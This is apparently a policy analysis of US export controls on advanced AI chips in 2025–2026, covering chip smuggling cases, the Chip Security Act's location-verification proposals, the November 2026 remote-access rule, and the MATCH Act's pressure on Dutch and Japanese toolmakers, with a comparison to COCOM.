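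Trump's own position was unclear. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cite sources saying that he approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times and that Lutnick stalled them. Yet he publicly supported Huang, and Huang told the senators that the president had telephoned him twice while he was out of his job. A White House spokesman said that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators and "not Chinese shell companies", but he was describing the administration's existing policy and did not endorse the bills in Congress. A veto would be an extreme step. Trump vetoed a defence bill once, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days.

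On 4 December, the day after the hearing, negotiators had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. According to Faisal, Bloomberg expected the text within days. The AI Overwatch Act was close to becoming law, but the GAIN AI Act had also looked promising in the autumn of 2025, and it did not pass.

### Shared motives or scandal?

The legislation was under way before the scandal. The Foreign Affairs Committee had backed the AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2 ten months before anyone in Congress was asking about Megaspeed, and the three bills were on their way into the defence bill in July. The main provision also has little to do with the allegations, which concerned a company in Singapore and the chips that might have passed through it. The provision bars direct sales of Blackwell chips for 18 months, and those sales were already prohibited. If Congress had simply been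 reacting to the news, it would probably have targeted intermediaries and smuggling rather than direct sales.

But the failure of the GAIN AI Act in 2025 is a reason not to overstate the importance of shared motives. The Act also had the support of hawks and safety advocates and a place in the Senate's defence bill, and Microsoft and Amazon backed it too. It failed because Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and in the summer of 2026 Nvidia was lobbying the White House to take the same position again. Agreement among the supporters could produce a bill and win a committee vote, but it had not yet overcome that opposition.

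The allegations weakened the opposition. Huang had been Nvidia's best advocate, with direct access to the president, but by December a Republican senator had told him on television that he was not believable. Nvidia also seems to have changed its position. Banks reminded Huang of the campaign against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" The allegations may also explain Scott's late endorsement, though he did not say what had decided him and might have given it anyway.

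Since 2025, the H200 licences had also shifted the argument from what might happen to specific companies and quantities, although the committee released the list of these only after the allegations had made it news. If Caputo and Curi's sources are right, the president had also become more willing to restrict sales, and his commerce secretary was the obstacle. With these changes, the bills might have passed without any scandal, but probably with more concessions to Nvidia.

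The most plausible account is that shared motives kept a coalition together for eighteen months, through a defeat, so that it had a finished bill ready in November 2026, and that the scandal made siding with Nvidia politically damaging in the few weeks when negotiators settled the text. Safety advocates benefited from both, but they had little control over the scandal, and almost none of the senators who turned on Huang gave their reasons. The 30-day review will apply when the president next wants to sell an advanced chip to Beijing, perhaps during another round of trade talks, and by then Nvidia may have regained its political allies.

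## Enforcement: smuggling, location checks and rented chips

A licence requirement only stops sellers who apply for a licence. Smugglers don't apply, and until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in another country without anyone needing a licence. China hawks and AI safety advocates both wanted to close these gaps, and they agreed on most of the measures needed to catch smugglers. But some safety advocates also hoped to use the same tools later for a purpose that hawks had not asked for.

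### How controlled chips reach China

Smuggling usually starts with a small company that orders servers from a distributor and says it will use them itself or sell them locally, but sends them on instead. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so it may never deal with the company that ends up with them. The goods are often transshipped, meaning they pass through a third country, where somebody can change the paperwork or packaging before the last leg to China.

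The Justice Department announced one such case, called Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million came by wire transfer from China to pay for the chips. Prosecutors also charged two other men and described a network of straw buyers who said the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, and the shipping papers listed the goods as ordinary computer parts. The authorities seized a little over $50 million in chips and cash, so they did not recover most of the $160 million.

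President Trump announced the H200 sales the same day. Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling a chip that Tencent would soon be allowed to import. With a licensed sale, officials at least know who the customer is, but the timing made it harder to argue that the H200 was too dangerous to sell to China.

Larger companies have also come under suspicion. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

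Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the scandal around Jensen Huang, is harder to judge because nobody has proved that it sent restricted chips to Chinese companies. ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that it began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 it took its present name, and all its shares passed to a British Virgin Islands company named after Alice Huang, the executive whom some American officials suspected of spying. By November 2023 her shares belonged to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman, Tan Yong Pong. Megaspeed's assets then grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion. Its revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to more than $294 million in 2024, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

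Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, partly over possible false declarations about server purchases. Officials questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport. They suspected she had played down her role in the company, but concluded they had too little evidence of a crime. In May 2026 the investment firm Culper Research quoted an employee as saying Huang was "actually still our boss". Culper is a short seller, which profits when share prices fall, so it had a reason to publish damaging claims. Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025, and that it runs a lawful business and has cooperated with BIS inspections.

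Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to carry out what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census could show whether any are missing, but not whether Chinese companies had been renting the rest, which would have been legal for most of the period in question. House Democrats have asked for records on whether officials mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

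The Commerce Department accidentally opened another route in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule without making clear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed licences to buy advanced chips. About a year later, it issued guidance saying it would enforce the licence requirement. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how many chips had been exported in the meantime, and that the guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

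### How many chips, and how many inspectors

The most widely quoted estimate is that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's organisation, uses it in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*. The 140,000 figure is the middle of a CNAS range that runs from about 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, so quoting it alone makes the estimate sound much firmer than it is.

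Even so, 140,000 smuggled chips would have been a large addition to China's supply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts Huawei's yearly production at 200,000 AI chips, and most of the smuggled chips would have been better than Huawei's. But by May 2026, BIS had approved about six times as many H200s for companies with Chinese ties as the number of chips smugglers are thought to have moved in 2024. If Nvidia had delivered them all, legal sales would have been a much bigger source of computing power than smuggling. Hawks who opposed the licences could therefore support strict enforcement while thinking smuggling was the smaller problem.

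Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has called chip smuggling "just a fact" and worried that the cases his officers catch are only "the tip of the iceberg". BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025 and fewer than 600 employees, who also write the rules and handle licence applications for everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. CNAS estimated that the chips smuggled in 2024 were worth around thirty times that budget. One export control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for fiscal 2026, which will pay for more investigators but not enough to visit every data centre that owns restricted chips.

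The main appeal of the Chip Security Act is that chips able to report their own location would reduce inspectors' work.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, first described the idea in the spring of 2025, when he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to track chips after their sale and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. On 15 May, he and seven other lawmakers introduced a bill that would require companies to include location-verification technology in AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The lead sponsor in the House is Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan.

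The bill says it may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence that disables a chip outside an approved area. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that a draft left out consumer hardware and postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until after a feasibility study.

The main requirement has also loosened. An August 2025 version of the text required a mechanism that "permits location verification" (House Rules Committee, 2025). By June 2026, the latest text required one that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern" (House Rules Committee, 2026). A company could meet the newer requirement without reporting where a chip was, as long as it could show that the chip had not gone to China or another forbidden country.

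The Commerce Department would choose which mechanisms to accept. One option is a regular inspection or stocktaking at the buyer's site. Another is for an American-headquartered company, or one of its subsidiaries, to certify that it still controls the chips. The strictest is a signal from the chip itself when it comes online. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the same choices. Depending on how strict the commerce secretary wanted to be, the act could produce anything from little more than annual paperwork to a worldwide tracking system.

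The deadlines have also changed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original bill with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The last column below shows when the March version's deadlines would fall if the bill were enacted in December 2026.

| Step | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
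| Exported chips need a basic security mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Companies must report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if judged appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

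Nvidia's newest chips in 2030 will probably be several generations beyond Blackwell, so the stronger mechanisms would arrive too late for most of the chips people were arguing about in 2026.

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

The signal-based option relies on nothing travelling faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 5 × 200 = 1,000 km from the server. A chip on China's southern island of Hainan, about 2,000 km from Singapore, would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply, so the chip that replied in 10 cannot be in China.

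The random number keeps the owner from preparing an answer in advance, and the key keeps another computer from answering in the chip's place. The method works only if the chip protects its key, because a smuggler who copied the key could have a machine in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

The calculation gives a maximum distance. The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 km, because cables take indirect routes and equipment along the way adds delays. A slow reply proves very little, since a busy network can slow the reply even from a chip in the next building. This suits inspectors, because a smuggler who wants a chip in China to seem close to Singapore can easily delay its signal but can't speed it up.

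The method's precision depends on where the servers are. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border and within 1,000 km of Guangzhou. A server there could rule out China only if the chip replied within about 1.4 milliseconds. Supporters of the method disagree about its accuracy. Tim Fist, a former engineer who also signed the letter against H20 sales, said that it could identify the country, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. In *The Chip Security Act*, a set of replies to the bill's opponents, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the method can place a chip within about 50 miles. A single server could do that only if the chip replied within 0.8 milliseconds, so the 50-mile figure assumes either many servers close to the data centres or several servers combining their measurements. Knowing the country is usually enough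 for catching smugglers.

A prompt reply shows only that a particular chip is somewhere inside a circle, not who is using it or for what. All of Megaspeed's chips could reply on time from South-East Asia while customers in Beijing used them all over the internet. When a chip fails to reply, BIS learns that it is missing, broken or unplugged, but not where it went. That would still be useful, because a buyer with 5,000 unresponsive chips would be an obvious place for a small enforcement office to start.

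### Back doors, audits and delay

Nvidia's position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a system, and Nvidia argues that any built for a government would eventually help hackers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that checking location with timed signals requires none of these. The owner would install and control a software update, which could not switch the chip off and would not have access to the chip's computations. The company would hold the location data and tell the government only if it found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Data centres with no internet connection could use inspections instead.

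This is a convincing defence of the bill's text, but it doesn't address what Congress might do next. Congress could still require kill switches in a later law, and Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Newsroom America, the new bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would check that licence before the chip could connect. This is close to the second half of his original plan. Hendrycks and his co-authors have also proposed chips that shut down when they cross a border without permission. So Nvidia has some reason to fear that location checks are a first step, even if its description of the present bill is wrong.

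On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the chip, citing American lawmakers' calls to add tracking. Nvidia said there were none. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, perhaps also to help Huawei. If Chinese customers stay away, hawks who oppose all such sales lose nothing, but it would be a serious setback for David Sacks and others who want China to depend on American chips, and for safety advocates who hope China will one day accept similar checks as part of an agreement.

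The chip industry's other objection is that the technology may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a public statement in which Nvidia called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The Fund also says prototypes already run on H100s.

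Nvidia also sells similar software, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Customers who run the software voluntarily want it to work, so neither the product nor the prototypes show how well the checks would withstand a smuggler trying to defeat them. They do make it hard to argue that the basic technique is infeasible. Trade groups want it validated "at a global deployment scale" first, but that would require deploying it.

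Rehman instead thinks the bill is too weak. Rehman admits to having no legal training, but the post quotes the text closely. The bill calls its inspections "periodic", so they need not be random. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move or borrow equipment before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits. The criticism is fair, although two-tonne server racks are hard to move in large numbers, and checking serial numbers would expose borrowed servers. "Periodic" also doesn't forbid surprise visits, so Commerce could fix this problem in its own rules.

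Rehman's complaint about the deadlines is harder to answer, since Commerce may use all the time Congress gives it. Rehman blames the delays mainly on pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association. That may be right, but the sponsors had given up the 180-day deadline at least seven months before the association's letter. Their August 2025 draft already allowed a year for the basic mechanisms. Rehman also suggests that humanity might not survive until December 2027 without such measures, a fear that few of the bill's supporters in Congress share.

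### Where a chip is and what it does

Hawks describe the bill as a measure against theft and smuggling, and for them it succeeds if fewer chips reach China. *Action Alert* (2026), from the hawkish lobbying group FDD Action, asked members of Congress to support the bill as a way "to detect and prevent" smuggling. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the chairman of the House committee on China said the bill would "make it harder to steal from us" and protect American jobs.

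Safety advocates want that too, but some also see the bill as a first step toward tracking every advanced chip in the world. One section would let Commerce record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Hawks could support the same record as a way to catch smugglers, so the two aims don't conflict yet.

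Hawks and safety advocates would disagree over chips inside the United States. The bill covers only chips sent to or moved within a foreign country, so it would not apply to a data centre in Texas, however large. Hawks would naturally stop there, because a chip in Texas has not been diverted to anyone. Safety advocates who worry about any developer losing control of a powerful system have to care about chips in Texas at least as much as chips in Malaysia, since American companies build the most capable models.

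AI safety advocates need more than a chip's location. To check a promise not to train certain models, an inspector would need to know roughly what the chips were doing. A chip, or the server around it, might keep a signed record of how long it had worked together with thousands of others, which would help to distinguish a big training run from ordinary use. Engineers would have to design the record so that the owner could not fake it and the inspector could not learn commercial secrets from it. This is much harder than timing a signal to locate a chip, and American and Chinese laboratories would have the same objections to it.

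The Center for AI Safety Action Fund does not ask for a broader system of checks. It argues for the bill almost entirely in hawkish terms, citing Chinese hypersonic missiles, the persecution of the Uyghurs and the AI race, and it assures readers that the bill "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". That is accurate, but a broader system would have to check what chips compute as well. Hendrycks, who runs the parent organisation, has publicly proposed much stronger controls on chips, so the longer-term aim is public. Still, a senator who relied on the assurance might feel misled if safety groups asked for checks on use a few years later.

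According to the list of benefits in the bill's August 2025 draft, better detection would allow "larger shipments" to more international partners. This answers the seven Republican senators' complaint about the Diffusion Rule, because a country that can prove where its chips are has a stronger case for buying more. It appeals less to safety advocates who want fewer places to be able to train dangerous models, because a country could pass every location check and still use the chips to train one.

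### Why renting escaped the rules

A Chinese developer can rent thousands of chips in a Malaysian data centre, train a model on them over the internet, and download its weights. Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border or change hands. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the chips stay where they are and the developer receives only the results of a calculation.

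In 2014, BIS confirmed its earlier view that renting out computers was not an export, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. This made sense when companies mainly rented computers to run websites or process payrolls, but it left a large gap once Washington began trying to deny China computing power.

The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by giving BIS clear authority over the remote use of controlled items as well as their export. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, with support from many members who disagreed about other chip controls. The bill is short and leaves the details to later rules.

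### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before Congress had finished. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the delivery of chips rather than declaring their rental an export. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case.

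The rule also applies if the use of a chip changes later. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local banks and two years later offers them to a Chinese AI company. The data centre's owner or operator would then need a licence, even though the chips had not moved. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements could be challenged, understandably, given the agency's earlier position. The Remote Access Security Act would make such challenges harder.

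The threshold for "significant" is 12 million performance points, or about 760 H100s or a little over 200 of the best Blackwell chips. This is strict: less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a licence, and well below the few thousand chips that DeepSeek reportedly used to train V3. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, but training a single large model across them would be slow and awkward.

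To comply, data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who owns and controls their customers. A Chinese company could rent through a shell company, as smugglers do when they buy chips, and BIS would need investigators to uncover this. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and threatens them with import restrictions and tougher licensing. It did not estimate how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the rule has worked.

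The new restrictions concern overseas data centres, and a chip that never leaves the United States has not been exported, so they don't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia. This worries hawks less than data centres in Malaysia do, because American authorities can at least demand an American provider's records. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the restrictions by citing the danger that adversaries will use AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. Safety advocates fear these misuses too, but the restrictions apply only to customers from the listed countries, so a start-up from London or Riyadh can rent as many chips as it can afford and train any model it wants.

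BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show people. It reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But the chips that rank videos can also train language models, and the large Chinese internet companies do both. To rely on the exception, a data centre in Singapore will need a way to tell which a customer is doing. American regulators have therefore begun to ask how people use exported chips, which a location signal cannot show.

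## The MATCH Act and pressure on allied toolmakers

Chinese companies smuggle and rent Nvidia chips because factories in China cannot make enough good ones. To catch up, those factories need machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. American companies have faced tight limits on selling these machines to China's advanced chipmakers since October 2022, but the Dutch and Japanese governments set their own rules, which are looser in places. The MATCH Act, one of the three chip bills that Congress may attach to the defence bill, would give both governments a few months to copy the American restrictions. If they refused, the United States would apply its restrictions to their companies directly.

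### What ASML and Tokyo Electron supply

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it deposits a thin film on a disc of silicon, projects a pattern onto the disc with light, and etches away unwanted material. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, competes with American firms such as Lam Research in deposition and etching machines. ASML dominates lithography, the step that uses light.

ASML has never shipped its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, but it has sold Chinese factories many of an older type that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these are immersion machines, which shine the light through a film of water to print finer patterns. SMIC has used them to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times.

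A ban on new sales would leave those machines running, so supporters of the MATCH Act care a lot about servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at their customers' factories full time to calibrate tools and replace worn parts. The United States bars American toolmakers from doing this work at China's advanced factories, but the Dutch and Japanese governments still allow it, even on machines that their companies could no longer sell there. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without servicing.

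ChinaTalk itself is more cautious. Most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers in China are Chinese and were hired locally, so the factories could employ them directly if the companies withdrew. Spare parts would be a bigger problem. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and it is unclear whether the bill would let their makers keep supplying them. A company in Beijing might be able to supply replacements, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of other parts. China's own etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, but its lithography machines are not, so losing ASML's help would probably hurt much more than losing Tokyo Electron's.

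The United States can regulate these foreign machines because they depend on American technology. For example, ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for them. Besides using the foreign direct product rule, BIS can claim authority over a foreign product if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent for goods going to China. The MATCH Act would reduce that share to zero. It would also cover any machine containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, as nearly every chip is. If ASML ignored the rules, the United States could fine it or cut it off from American suppliers.

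### The agreements of 2023

The Biden administration mainly relied on persuasion. In January 2023, American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an unpublished understanding in Washington. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. Neither government named China as the target. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, recalls that the decision was controversial in Tokyo, where some policymakers and business leaders feared provoking Beijing and hurting companies with many Chinese customers.

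Washington also applied some pressure. In October 2023 it claimed control over exports to certain Chinese factories of two older ASML models that Dutch controls did not cover. The Dutch government took over licensing those models in September 2024. In December 2024 BIS extended its authority to many more foreign tools but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, so both governments kept control of their own companies' exports.

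The exemption left the servicing gap open. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study comparing today's controls with those of the Cold War, notes that Trump officials negotiated with both governments in 2025 to restrict maintenance at Chinese factories. The talks seem to have achieved little, since ASML and Tokyo Electron were still maintaining equipment there in 2026.

### What the bill would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026. Under the bill, American officials would have 60 days to list the tools and Chinese factories that needed controls, and would start negotiating with allies at once. After 150 days they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted matching controls. If any had not, the United States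 would restrict that country's exports itself until the country adopted its own controls.

Pete Ricketts sponsored the U.S. Senate version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) with three colleagues, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. The bill covers a tool if China cannot make enough of comparable quality to meet 75 per cent of demand. Tarun Chhabra described a similar test in 2022, when he wanted to restrict only what a rival would take years to copy. The bill exempts exports to existing foreign-owned factories in China.

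The chip industry disliked the first version, and the sponsors soon softened it. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported on 16 April that a new draft had dropped many restrictions, including a countrywide ban on a type of etching tool that Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. The draft kept a countrywide limit on ASML's immersion machines. A countrywide limit is stricter than one on named factories but easier to enforce, because nobody has to check whether a factory making car chips has passed its machine to SMIC.

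The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. In June Baumgartner offered a further revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the House defence bill. The table compares this revision with the original bill.

| | Bill of April 2026 | Baumgartner's text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days | 240 days |
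| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest deadline if enacted in December 2026 | August 2027 | October 2027 |
| Applications to supply the listed factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Applications to service tools there | Policy of denial | Licence needed, but no policy of denial |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The change to the servicing clause could matter more than the extra three months. The original clause would have required ASML's engineers to leave the listed factories, whereas the revision would let them work there with permission, which would depend on who reviewed the applications. A government that had approved hundreds of thousands of H200s for Chinese companies might well approve repairs too. Supporters of the bill want to take such choices away from the president, but they have left him considerable discretion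 over servicing.

The House texts of the MATCH Act would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates their permanence when it suggests that the act would carve the controls "into stone". The Senate bill, however, has no expiry date.

### The Dutch campaign against the bill

Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's net revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). IO+'s earlier *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that a ban on both selling and servicing machines in China would put up to $9 billion in sales at risk. The softened bill might cost ASML less, because the company could presumably still sell older, non-immersion machines to factories making ordinary chips, and might get licences for some repairs.

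The Dutch government has fought the bill for months. Its ministers had made two trips to Washington over it by late June (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). He warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all.

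The Dutch government's main objection is that it should decide what Dutch companies export. It already restricts some of ASML's machines and does not dispute that some exports to China need limits. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, took a similar position and said that allies must agree on controls.

The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported European complaints about the bill in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The article quoted Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten, who called the bill "extremely unwise", and said the Dutch foreign minister had criticised such measures while visiting Beijing. Whether or not the bill passes, China benefits from disagreement among the countries that make chipmaking tools.

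Japan has similar interests. IO+ names Tokyo Electron and the lithography machine makers Canon and Nikon as companies the bill could affect. The fears Park describes from 2023 would be stronger under a bill that also covers servicing, since Beijing could retaliate against Japanese firms for a decision made in Washington. Park argues that the United States should acknowledge that its controls cost some allies more than others and help offset the difference. The Senate bill goes a little way towards this by asking officials to assess "positive incentives", but it provides no money.

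American toolmakers complain that their Dutch and Japanese competitors can do business in China that they cannot, so they would gain if the bill closed that gap. But they would lose sales if Congress added new restrictions for everyone, which is why the first draft upset them too. The June text forbids officials to extend the deadline in a way that would put American companies at a disadvantage to allied ones. In Yandle's terms, toolmakers such as Lam Research would be bootleggers who support a rule because it also binds their competitors.

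By early December it was uncertain whether the defence bill would include the MATCH Act. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, thought the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, although he expected Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. On 8 December IO+ reported that Sjoerdsma was about to hold two days of talks in Washington.

### The COCOM precedent

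The United States and its allies have shared a set of export controls before. In 1949 the United States helped create the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan and most of NATO belonged. Officials met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, including computers, telecoms equipment and machine tools. COCOM was an informal agreement rather than a treaty, which suited governments that did not want to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade.

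*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that COCOM had unusually good conditions for cooperation. Its members faced the same military threat, and the Soviet Union was not central to the world economy. Decisions also required unanimity, so even a small country could block changes to the control list. China threatens the Netherlands less directly than the Soviet Union did and buys far more Dutch goods. The study concludes that the interests of the United States and its allies overlap only narrowly, and that cooperation depends on Washington keeping the controls selective.

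COCOM's controls became less selective because the line between civilian and military technology was hard to maintain, the United States used the controls for wider foreign policy aims, and American politicians competed to look tough. In 1976 a Pentagon report argued for controlling the know-how behind products as well as the products themselves. It even warned that ordinary commercial use of computers would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. On that reasoning almost anything could go on the list, and as the list grew, allied companies lost more sales and their governments had less reason to enforce it.

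Like COCOM's controls, the chip controls have expanded, from selected chips and tools in 2022 to memory, rented computing power and now repairs. Some of this growth was hard to avoid. Supporters of the MATCH Act can fairly say that it closes a gap in an old control rather than adding a new one, though COCOM's officials probably thought the same about many of their additions.

The most famous breach of COCOM's rules also involved manufacturing equipment. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had unusually advanced propellers, which made them quieter and harder to track. Investigators learned that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. A hawk can cite this as a reason not to trust allies to police their own companies. But both countries had already agreed to COCOM's rules, so formal alignment of the kind the MATCH Act demands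 was not enough without enforcement.

Coercion had already gone badly in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. He ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to halt work, with little consultation. European governments told the companies to carry on, and he withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would go the same way. The Dutch and the Japanese have negotiated for years, would get a deadline rather than a surprise, and have already tolerated some American authority over their tools. They also put up with threats over Greenland and NATO and with losing access to an American AI model, which ChinaTalk considers bigger grievances than a few export rules.

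The comparison suggests that the alliance would survive, but it is less reassuring about enforcement. An ally can stay in NATO and still investigate its exporters slowly. BIS has few officers abroad and would rely on Dutch and Japanese authorities to find out whether an engineer had visited a factory in Shanghai. Those authorities would have more reason to look hard for violations if they had helped write the rule.

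It is hard to say how much COCOM achieved. In 1978 a Pentagon official said the controls on electronics had helped give the United States a lead of two to five years, but soon afterwards the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The main Soviet problem, according to the study, was an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained, and Chinese companies do not have that problem.

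### Persuasion, pressure and motive

The bill's sponsors argued for it on grounds of competition. Baumgartner said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that he wanted the United States and its allies to "move in lockstep" to defend their technological edge. FDD Action (2026) endorsed the 150-day deadline and the threat behind it. The stated reasons in all three versions of the bill concern military power and the chip industry, and none mentions accidents, engineered pathogens or loss of control.

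People's motives for supporting export controls seem to have made very little difference to whether they favor coercing the Dutch. The debate has mostly been between people who expect pressure to work and people who expect it to damage cooperation. Someone worried about AI catastrophe could be on either side, and it is hard to find a separate safety argument. The Senate sponsors, led by a hawk, wrote that a diplomatic agreement was "the best and most sustainable path", but they kept the threat of coercion.

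Ricketts, a China hawk, objected in 2025 to Biden's limits on chip sales to partner countries, but a year later he sponsored a bill to overrule two allied governments. These positions are consistent if his priority is countering China, because a data centre in Warsaw that buys Nvidia chips is a customer Huawei has lost, while an ASML engineer in Shanghai helps to make Huawei's chips. David Sacks, who wants to sell China American chips to keep it dependent on them, also has a reason to deny it the machines for making its own.

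Safety advocates have their own reasons to want tool controls, which keep advanced chipmaking in a few countries. That matters most to people who hope for a verifiable agreement on AI. They also need Dutch and Japanese cooperation more than hawks do, because both countries would have to help enforce such an agreement, possibly for decades. The international agency that Belfield imagined would give other governments a role in overseeing AI, whereas the MATCH Act offers allies consultation about which tools to restrict but no say in how the chips are used.

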